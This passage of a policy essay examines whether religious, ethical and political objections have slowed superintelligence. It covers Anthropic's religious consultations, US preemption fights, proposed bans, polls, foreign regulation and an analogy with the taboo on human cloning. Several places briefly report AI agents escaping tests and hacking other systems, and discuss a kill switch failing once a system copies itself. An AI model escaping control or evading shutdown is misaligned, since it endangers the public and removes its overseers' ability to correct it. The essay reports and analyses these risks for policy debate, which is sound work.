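The writer Luke Burgis turned down an invitation to Anthropic's meetings. According to Huxiu, he suspected the company wanted religious thinkers to lend moral credibility to a direction it had already chosen. Several people who did attend told the New York Times that they left without knowing how their views would affect the company's decisions, and a spokesperson declined to explain how Anthropic was using what it had learned. Participants had to sign confidentiality agreements, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the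 meetings influenced the company.

Other participants defended the company. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University, rejected the charge of "ethics washing" and said he thought Anthropic was sincere. But he said that even in the room there was a question of what to do with the information. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan, of the University of Notre Dame, was impressed by how seriously the staff took religion. The Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz doubts that it is useful to ask whether executives are sincere, and would rather look at their actions and the incentives their business model creates. Her approach seems right, because a sincere company can still ignore advice that would cost it money.

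Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says the company has consulted more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and hopes their ideas will inform Claude's training and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. It reports that, after scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before taking a consequential action, and misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. The researchers did not yet know whether the improvement came from the reminder or just from pausing.

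This is good evidence that at least one consultation influenced Anthropic's research, though the idea is not distinctively religious. It does not answer Burgis's question of whether the guests could change the direction of the whole project. To show that they could, Anthropic would have to name a model it delayed or decided not to build because of the guests' advice.

Drawing moral advice from religion in general also raises problems. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane objects that treating religion as a rule book favours traditions centred on scripture, such as Christianity and Islam, and distorts those that do not see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like the "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, but a minority who think nobody should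 build superintelligence would have little effect on that average. Even a chatbot that gave their view its proper weight would still be the product of a company trying to build superintelligence.

Olah's company has not taken the Church's advice on racing, but it has reportedly tried to influence the Church. According to Huxiu's account of the New York Times report, Olah's team privately urged the pope's advisers to take seriously the possibility that AI models are conscious. The encyclical still denied that AI has any experience.

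## Have the objections changed law and policy?

Employees and religious advisers can only ask a company to slow down, but a law could require every American company to do so at once. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026. People who object to superintelligence have had more success stopping legislation they disliked, most clearly with the defeat of two attempts in 2025 to prevent American states from regulating AI. But they had many allies in that fight, most of whom had other concerns.

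### The first attempt to block state laws

Preemption is a federal rule that blocks US states from making their own laws on a subject. It matters for AI because Congress has done so little that the states have written most of the binding rules. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate's version would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funds from a $42 billion programme that brings broadband to underserved areas.

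The halt was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters reasonably complained that a company selling the same model in every state might have to follow fifty sets of rules.

On 23 June 2025 a coalition of faith leaders wrote to the leaders of both houses to oppose the halt (Logos & Sofia coalition, 2025). The coalition included Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, the imam Abdullah Antepli and the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They argued that the people closest to a community often understand its needs best, and that the halt would shut religious communities out of decisions about AI in schools, courts and hospitals. They called the broadband condition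 "coercion". The National Association of Evangelicals added in its own statement that people, not machines, are made in the image of God.

This was an objection about consent, but it concerned who should write the rules for AI, not whether anyone should build superintelligence, which the signatories never mentioned. They wanted to protect children, workers and victims of fake pornography, and they told Congress that they were not asking it "to halt progress".

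A week later the halt came close to passing. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had opposed it but agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. In a letter, 130 organisations pointed out that a state law would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so laws protecting children online could still be blocked. Cruz would not remove those words, and Blackburn abandoned the deal. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, attributes her change of mind to the letter. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the halt out of the bill.

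Accounts of who deserves the credit differ:

- A consumer advocate quoted by CalMatters (2025) thought pressure from a wide range of groups was the key. The National Association of Evangelicals was among them, along with the Teamsters union and the civil rights group NAACP.
- Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* credits labour groups, state officials and advocates for children's privacy.
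- AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) emphasises conservatives, including Republican governors and the activist Mike Davis, who urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators.
- Cruz blamed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, among others, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

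The timing suggests that the faith leaders were not decisive. Blackburn made her deal with Cruz after they had sent their letter, and dropped it after receiving a different letter. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents, and a Republican senator has more reason to listen to those officials than to a new interfaith coalition.

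But the fight was much closer than the final vote. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and even he voted to remove the halt after the deal collapsed. A little extra pressure can matter when one or two senators can decide the result, and few Tennessee Republicans can safely ignore evangelicals.

After the halt was defeated, California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The halt would have made such a law costly or impossible to enforce. The law does not forbid companies to build superintelligence, but it gives the public a way to learn about some of the dangers.

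### The second attempt

In November 2025 the White House, technology companies and their allies in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Faith leaders objected again in a letter dated 24 November, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies for AI safety laws. They reused most of the June letter, but many more people signed this one, including nearly twenty rabbis, a member of the Buddhism & AI Initiative and Mat Staver, who founded the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel.

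Another signatory, Zachary Davis, runs Faith Matters, the Latter-day Saint group that received a grant from the Future of Life Institute. But outside money probably doesn't explain the letter, because Kim and most of the June signatories had taken the same position five months earlier, and Staver, as a conservative, would have supported states' rights without an AI safety group's influence.

On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators had removed the preemption measure by the end of the week (Jones, *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*). *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation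 credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, though a lobbying group has good reason to describe its own side as broad. Republican leaders also had other reasons to give way, because a quarrel over AI could have delayed a bill that funds the military, and 99 senators had rejected a similar idea that summer.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so whether those laws stand depends on judges.

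### How preemption lost ground

A bipartisan draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, revived preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. These state laws matter most to people worried about superintelligence. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

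On 16 September a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked senators for mandatory federal safety standards. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also asked them not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". By December the three most serious bills on frontier AI all left stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

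Religious and ethical objections probably contributed less to this shift than the models did. Bullock dates the change in Washington's mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, the administration had dismissed national security worries and dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. By early June Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The hack of Hugging Face followed in July. Objectors had warned of something like this for years, so their arguments were familiar when politicians wanted an explanation, but those arguments had persuaded few of them before.

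### A narrower religious demand

In April 2026, twenty religious leaders made a much more specific request to the senior members of the House and Senate armed services committees. Axios quotes them as saying that every great faith considers taking a life "a grave and solemn act", and that the decision "must never be delegated to a machine". Defense Department policy already requires autonomous systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The leaders objected that this phrase is ill-defined and that the defence secretary can change the policy at any time without asking Congress.

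Putting the policy into law would solve the second problem. It would solve the first only if Congress also defined "appropriate", which is harder. A commander who approves a hundred computer-recommended targets an hour exercises some judgement, but perhaps not the kind the leaders have in mind.

This is an intrinsic objection, since making the weapons more accurate would not resolve it. It is also much easier to turn into law than an intrinsic objection to superintelligence. Because the government buys the weapons, it can set conditions on them in the annual defence bill without regulating an industry. But a company could obey such a law and still build a superintelligence, provided the system was not allowed to choose whom to kill.

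If Congress adopts the idea, it will be hard to say how much the letter contributed, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance had caused widespread concern before the leaders wrote it.

### What the public wants

Objectors often say that the public agrees with them. In a 2025 poll of about 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The figure combines both answers, so it does not show how many people would accept superintelligence if it were safe.

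The question also made caution easy to choose. Few people want a company to build something dangerous before anyone knows how to control it, and the wording did not mention that a superintelligence might cure diseases or that China might build one first.

Organisations with less stake in the results have also found strong support for caution. In 2025 Gallup polled Americans jointly with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in technology. Asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. This question did mention a drawback of caution, but it also covered data security, so some of the 80% may have been thinking of their personal data rather than superintelligence. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre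 run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

In a British poll, support for regulating AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. YouGov conducted the poll in early 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. 87% of people supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, but only 60% supported banning AI "smarter than humans". Many people evidently want safety tests but not a ban, although someone who thought no superintelligence could pass the tests might see little difference.

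Support for the six-month pause proposed in 2023 also varied with the wording of the question. YouGov asked Americans about it in several ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. The research organisation Rethink Priorities used a more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Most respondents therefore still favour caution when asked quite different questions, but the majority can shrink by ten points or more.

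Polls about superintelligence may now be harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "The Era of Super Intelligence". Someone asked next year whether to ban superintelligence might reasonably think the question is about the chatbot on her phone. Pollsters will have to describe the system they mean instead of just calling it superintelligence.

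None of these polls measures how much people care. A voter can tell a pollster that superintelligence should wait and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices. A majority in a poll also would not amount to the informed, collective consent that Häggström asks for, since most respondents have never had to weigh the arguments.

### The election and the new bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2026) in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide many races, apart from some local contests and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured safety laws did well, while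 the industry's groups did poorly. Politicians notice such results, so the election may make strong legislation more likely, even though it was not a vote on superintelligence.

By 17 September, before the election, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Mark Warner explained the delay to reporters: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The same article describes Kennedy's plan to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems. Such a mechanism would help only if people noticed the danger in time and the system had not copied itself elsewhere.

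Five other proposals differ a good deal in what they could stop:

| Proposal | Main measure | Could it stop anyone building superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban, and a pause in advanced AI until a new agency has set rules | Yes, in the United States |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | No new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | Only by limiting computing power |
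| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government testing inside companies, and limits on how fast abilities grow | Yes, if the regulator chose to |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | It could stop the release, but perhaps not the building |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent checks and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal standards | Perhaps, if the regulator acted early enough |

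Only the first would prohibit superintelligence outright. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced it on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". AP's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress.

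The ban Sanders and Casar propose goes further than the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* because it would be permanent. Someone with an intrinsic objection would want a permanent ban, but Sanders and Casar give reasons of risk and consent. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites AI systems that escaped human control and broke into other companies' computers, and Sanders says that the people, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", must determine humanity's future. If the people later decided they wanted a safe superintelligence, they would first have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

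The definition is a more serious problem. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's best models arguably meet the first test already, because they equal skilled people at programming, mathematics, translation and much else. Read literally, the ban could cover products that millions of people use, and the proposed agency would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors presumably do not intend this, but a court might have to determine their intent.

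Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would leave existing data centres running, so companies could continue to train models and look for ways to do more with the same machines. The bill is notable mainly because a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) justifies it by quoting both the 2023 pause letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, including the statement's two conditions. Few other bills show so directly where an idea came from. However, a single senator can put an open letter into a bill without wider support, and this bill did not become law.

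The SAFE AI Act has better prospects because one of its three sponsors is a Republican. It would let a federal centre for AI standards limit how quickly a company improves its models and require "meaningful human oversight" of that work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which many people expect to produce superintelligence. Government evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, so a company could not avoid the rules by keeping a dangerous model secret.

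However, the regulator could decide not to use these powers, and the president influences who runs it. Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt work almost immediately. If the new Congress passed the act in its first week, the main measures would begin in mid-2028, the year by which OpenAI hopes to have a fully autonomous AI researcher.

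### Trump's case for going ahead

Any of these bills would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said the United States would only encourage AI and would lead it safely and responsibly, with the Justice Department watching closely.

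One of Trump's reasons was competition. Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, reports his view that whoever masters the technology first wins. This is a strong argument if a superintelligence would obey its makers, because a government that had one could dominate those that did not. It fails if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, because the first country to build one would lose control of it. The argument therefore holds only if the control problem is solved, or is at least easier than the people working on it believe.

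A better version of the argument, which does not depend on winning, is that if the United States stopped and China carried on, Americans would still face the danger and have less influence over it. That is a good reason to doubt a purely American ban, but also a reason to negotiate with China. Trump, however, rejected international control in the same speech.

He also refused to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Delay would mean losing real benefits, but even Bostrom weighs them against the chance that everyone dies. Trump compared that chance to climate change, saying that the people now predicting disaster from AI had once said everyone would be dead in 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the United Nations report Trump apparently had in mind contained no such prediction. The report also described a different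 danger, so an error in it would be little evidence about AI. Some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the heads of the companies building it. Two of them, Altman and Amodei, were due to brief the Security Council the next day (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Trump's administration has been less permissive than his speech suggested. A week after the speech, it agreed an accord with the industry, when Vice President Vance said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has given frontier companies until 31 December to hire outside safety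 auditors. Roytburg reports that the administration had earlier stalled the release of Mythos, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

The president mocks the objectors but has adopted some of the checks they wanted, apparently because of concerns about hacking and national security. He could drop these checks as easily as he introduced them. The checks also don't meet the consent objection, because the decision still rests with a few people, who now include officials as well as executives.

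### Europe, Britain and China

Before the UN meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not support the call.

The European Union already has binding rules. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after their AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

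These powers are better suited to controlling what companies sell than what they build. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research puts such tests beyond its reach. If they are right, a company could build a superintelligence in California, use it only internally and never come under the act. The Commission could keep the product off the European market, but that would do little to protect Europeans if the system had already escaped.

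Objectors can claim modest credit for the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the act to cover general-purpose AI before most politicians had heard of the technology. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the EU scrambling to change the act to deal with generative models, which produce text and images. ChatGPT's popularity probably did more than any lobbyist to prompt that change.

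In Britain, ControlAI has asked members of Parliament individually to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the two houses had done so, the Guardian reported, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, also backed the campaign. A politician risks little by signing a statement, and the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for companies building these systems in its 2024 manifesto, before most of the signatures. At the UN in September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for "a single set of global principles and standards" that would unlock AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks, which is some way short of a prohibition.

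China's government has not proposed a ban either, but official warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life.

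There is no sign that Western ethicists or churches influenced the essay. The escapes at American companies would be enough to worry a party that values control as much as China's does, and China, being somewhat behind in the race, has its own reasons to suggest that everyone slow down. The essay is also not binding, and Chinese companies are still building more capable models. But Americans who oppose any slowdown often assume that China would never agree to one, and the essay's publication in the party's own journal makes that harder to take for granted.

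## Could superintelligence be stopped as human cloning was?

No government has yet stopped anyone from building superintelligence. People who think governments could do so often cite human cloning, which hardly anybody attempts even where it is legal. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AI could have legal personality, lists cloning, biological weapons and chemical weapons as examples of existing red lines, then turns to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Whether the cloning example helps the objectors depends on what held cloning back.

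### A taboo without a police state

In September 2023 a group of people who all thought AI was dangerous debated online whether to pause it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible or whether it would make things worse. One argument for a pause was that if the world came to believe advanced AI would kill everyone, a taboo would keep people from building it, and no world government would have to enforce a ban. Nobody seems to have cloned a baby, for example, and preventing it has not required a police state.

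Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already argued that such restraint is common. For decades, American regulators did not allow human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued the cloning or genetic modification of people, though most never made an agreement with one another about it. Grace also thinks people exaggerate what coordination requires. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people can see that it would do them no good. If an uncontrollable superintelligence would ruin whoever built it, people who understood this would have as little reason to build one.

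Anyone can confirm the point about sand by eating a mouthful, but there is no comparably safe way to test a superintelligence. The people who run AI companies have heard the arguments about danger and carried on.

Some people also said human cloning was inevitable. Richard Seed, the physicist who announced that he would clone a person, wrote in *Wired* in 1998: "If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 the magazine predicted on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months, and the head of a cloning company told its reporter that the work was "too bloody easy". Dave Karpf explains why they were wrong in *the myth of technological inevitability*. A university scientist could not have cloned a baby alone. A whole team would have had to deceive the board that reviewed its experiments and risk their careers on a method that usually failed even in sheep. Public money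 also pays for most basic research, and private investors rarely replace it while the science is so uncertain.

Karpf says AI executives make the same claim of inevitability, and he thinks they use it to avoid explaining why anyone should want what they are building. That criticism is fair, but his explanation of why human cloning failed suggests that AI would be harder to stop. AI companies already have the laboratories, teams and money, and they reward their researchers for developing AI, whereas trying to clone a human would have got a scientist fired.

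### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett took the other side in the 2023 debate in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, and he counted cloning among the moratoriums that had turned into indefinite bans. But he objected that a ban on AI could last for more than a few decades only if a global police state enforced it.

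He reasoned that any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to eliminate tax havens, because a small country gains so much by being one, and advanced AI would be worth far more. Training would also keep getting cheaper. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and by one estimate the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition halved about every nine months. If both trends held, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $2.5 million in five years. To enforce the ban, governments would eventually have to watch small laboratories everywhere and suppress research papers that would ordinarily count as free speech.

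When someone raised the example of cloning, Barnett answered that several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build advanced AI, which he thought had never been true of cloning. He added that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars and produce one baby, whereas a company that had trained an AI once could copy it. He expected the rewards from AI to be larger and to come sooner. He also said that AI runs on chips that people want for video games too, and that few people feel disgust at a chatbot. His opponent replied that governments would at first need to ban only huge concentrations of chips, and that disgust might come once robots could do people's jobs.

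Barnett's point about companies has become much stronger since 2023. His point about falling costs counts mainly against a permanent ban. If training took ten years to become too cheap to police, a ban would still give safety researchers ten more years, more than most advocates of a pause have asked for. Grace had complained of this habit of treating any temporary delay as worthless. Barnett himself said he was quite uncertain about a brief pause.

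### Valuable technologies that people declined

Cloning may be a poor test of restraint because so few people wanted it. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, looked for harder tests. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others, or because of ethical concerns. It had investigated three by October 2023, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up:

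- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, in countries that restricted it.
- Trials that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

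Genetic engineering of humans appears only on a list of plausible cases that nobody had investigated.

These sums suggest that societies can turn down enormous benefits, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives a strong reason for doubt by pointing out that it is unclear who could have collected the money. Ending a pandemic a month sooner would have been worth trillions to the world, but Pfizer would have received only a little of that. An AI company can charge every user of its model, so it faces a temptation that the vaccine makers did not.

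The geoengineering case also suggests that a taboo among scientists can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts doubted that a research taboo would work for AI, since the field was already large and many people had built careers in it.

### Does opposition only divert research?

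Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted that people would merge with machines, argued in 2005 that moral opposition does not stop technology. He thought the controversy over embryonic stem cells had only sped up work on other ways of reaching the same goal, such as turning skin cells directly into other kinds of cell. He expected economic forces to overcome any restriction not imposed by a worldwide totalitarian state.

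He was right about the cells, as Shinya Yamanaka's method of reprogramming ordinary cells appeared the following year. But the diversion gave most objectors what they wanted, because they had opposed destroying embryos, not growing replacement tissue. And no one found another route to a cloned baby.

Opposition to superintelligence could lead companies to turn to narrow systems that design drugs or manage power grids, in which case the objectors would have succeeded. It could also lead researchers to look for ways to build superintelligence with less equipment, which would leave the objectors worse off than before because inspectors would find the work harder to detect. The outcome depends largely on whether customers and governments want superintelligence itself or only some of the things it might produce.

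### The two cases compared

| | Cloned babies | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and military value | Little profit and no clear military use | Potentially enormous |
| Who pays | Fringe groups and a few private backers | Rich companies and their investors |
| The forbidden act | Putting a cloned embryo into a womb | Reaching a disputed level of general ability |
| Visibility | One embryo transfer is easy to hide, but dozens are not | Large data centres are easy to see, but not what they are training |
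| Safer substitute | Fertility treatment | Narrow AI, for some purposes |
| Scientists' views | Almost all opposed | Divided |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the child and the woman carrying it | Possibly everyone, including the builders |
| Progress when objections came | One cloned sheep | Early warnings, but no mass campaign until capable models were on sale |

The most important difference between human cloning and superintelligence is probably expected profit. Aaron Levine, who surveyed stem cell scientists, predicted in AFP's *Cloning for medicine* (2016) that human cloning would disappear because there was "not ultimately enough demand" and other methods could do most of what it offered. Cloning had no military use either, since a cloned soldier would take as long to grow up as anyone else. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that an official American commission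 on competition with China has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

States have given up weapons with military value, including biological ones. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for building the means to halt AI, acknowledges that no historical analogy is perfect. Many of the technologies that countries restricted had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful just before its development has to stop. Governments would be asking companies to give up their next model when their revenue from AI was at its highest.

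Frontier AI companies do not depend on public money as biologists did, so lawmakers would have to ban the work itself, which is politically harder than refusing to fund it.

Large AI projects are easier to detect than human cloning, which helps people who want to stop AI, though less than it might seem. An embryo transfer takes place in private and a cloned child would look like any other, whereas a large data centre uses as much power as a town. But AI Impacts points out that while anyone can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

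Infertile couples could usually have a child through treatments other than cloning. Narrow AI is likewise an adequate substitute for superintelligence if the aim is a better cancer scan, but it is a poor one for an employer who wants a machine that can do any office job or a government that wants to outthink its rivals.

Agreement among scientists made cloning disreputable. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, which argues for a legal ban, acknowledges that cloning to produce children "is not part of any respectable research agenda." A biologist who cloned a baby would lose colleagues' respect, as He Jiankui did when he edited embryos. Building more capable general models, however, is the main research agenda of the best-paying employers in AI, and a researcher who makes a breakthrough in automated research can expect a better job offer.

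A single violation would also matter more for superintelligence than for cloning. One cloned baby might suffer badly, but the harm would not spread to everyone else. AI Impacts notes that the risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a rule that most countries obey prevents most of the danger. If one superintelligence could endanger the whole world, a ban that worked only as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

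Turing's warning came decades before capable machines, but opposition to superintelligence became a political movement late. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Opponents of human cloning, by contrast, began objecting before anyone had made a cloned human embryo that could yield stem cells.

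Superintelligence does not exist yet, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats as an advantage. Its proposed treaty would prevent a danger from arising, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty limits the spread of a weapon that countries already have. The paper's precedent is the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before armies relied on such weapons. But armies gave up little because they had other ways to fight, so that ban too avoided the hardest problem, which is getting countries to give up something they value.

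### Where does a tool end?

The disputes over human cloning and superintelligence are most alike in the lines people have drawn between research cloning and cloned babies, and between useful AI tools and superintelligence. In both cases, the permitted work provides much of the knowledge needed for the forbidden work.

With cloning, however, the place to draw the line was obvious, because a cloned embryo must be put into a womb to be born, and a doctor knows when she is doing that. AI development has no step that clear. A model that writes software for a hospital can also write software for training its successor, and its developers may not know what a larger version can do until they have trained it.

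The ban on blinding lasers avoids a similar difficulty by covering only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, so surgeons can still use theirs. This approach does not work for a general-purpose model, which has no specific purpose.

Legislators could instead judge a model by what it can do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, examines a bill by Sanders and Casar that takes this approach. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already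 in use. Criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

It makes sense to forbid some abilities short of superintelligence, since a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But these abilities come in degrees. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research accounted for most of the acceleration. A court would have to decide whether that counted as "greatly" under the bill. Casar now also wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The present bill uses that term once without defining it.

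Computing power is easier to measure. One suggestion in the 2023 debate was to forbid models trained with more computing power than GPT-4. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so the rule comes closest to the clear line that placing an embryo in a womb provided for cloning. But if the computation needed for a given ability halved every nine months, the limit would have to fall by about 60% a year to keep forbidding the same abilities. Companies have since trained models with far more computing power than GPT-4, so applying that limit today would ban many popular products.

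The British government prefers to regulate AI when people use it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Two weeks later, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Britain's cloning law likewise controls what people do with an embryo. But unlike an embryo in a dish, which can't harm anyone outside the laboratory, an AI model can escape while its developer is still testing it.

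Lawmakers could therefore draw a line for general models, but only a rough one. They would have to set it well short of superintelligence and give up some useful AI. Human cloning was stopped without the similar safety margin that Capron proposed, perhaps because so few people wanted a cloned baby. A margin would matter much more for AI because several of the world's richest companies want to build superintelligence.

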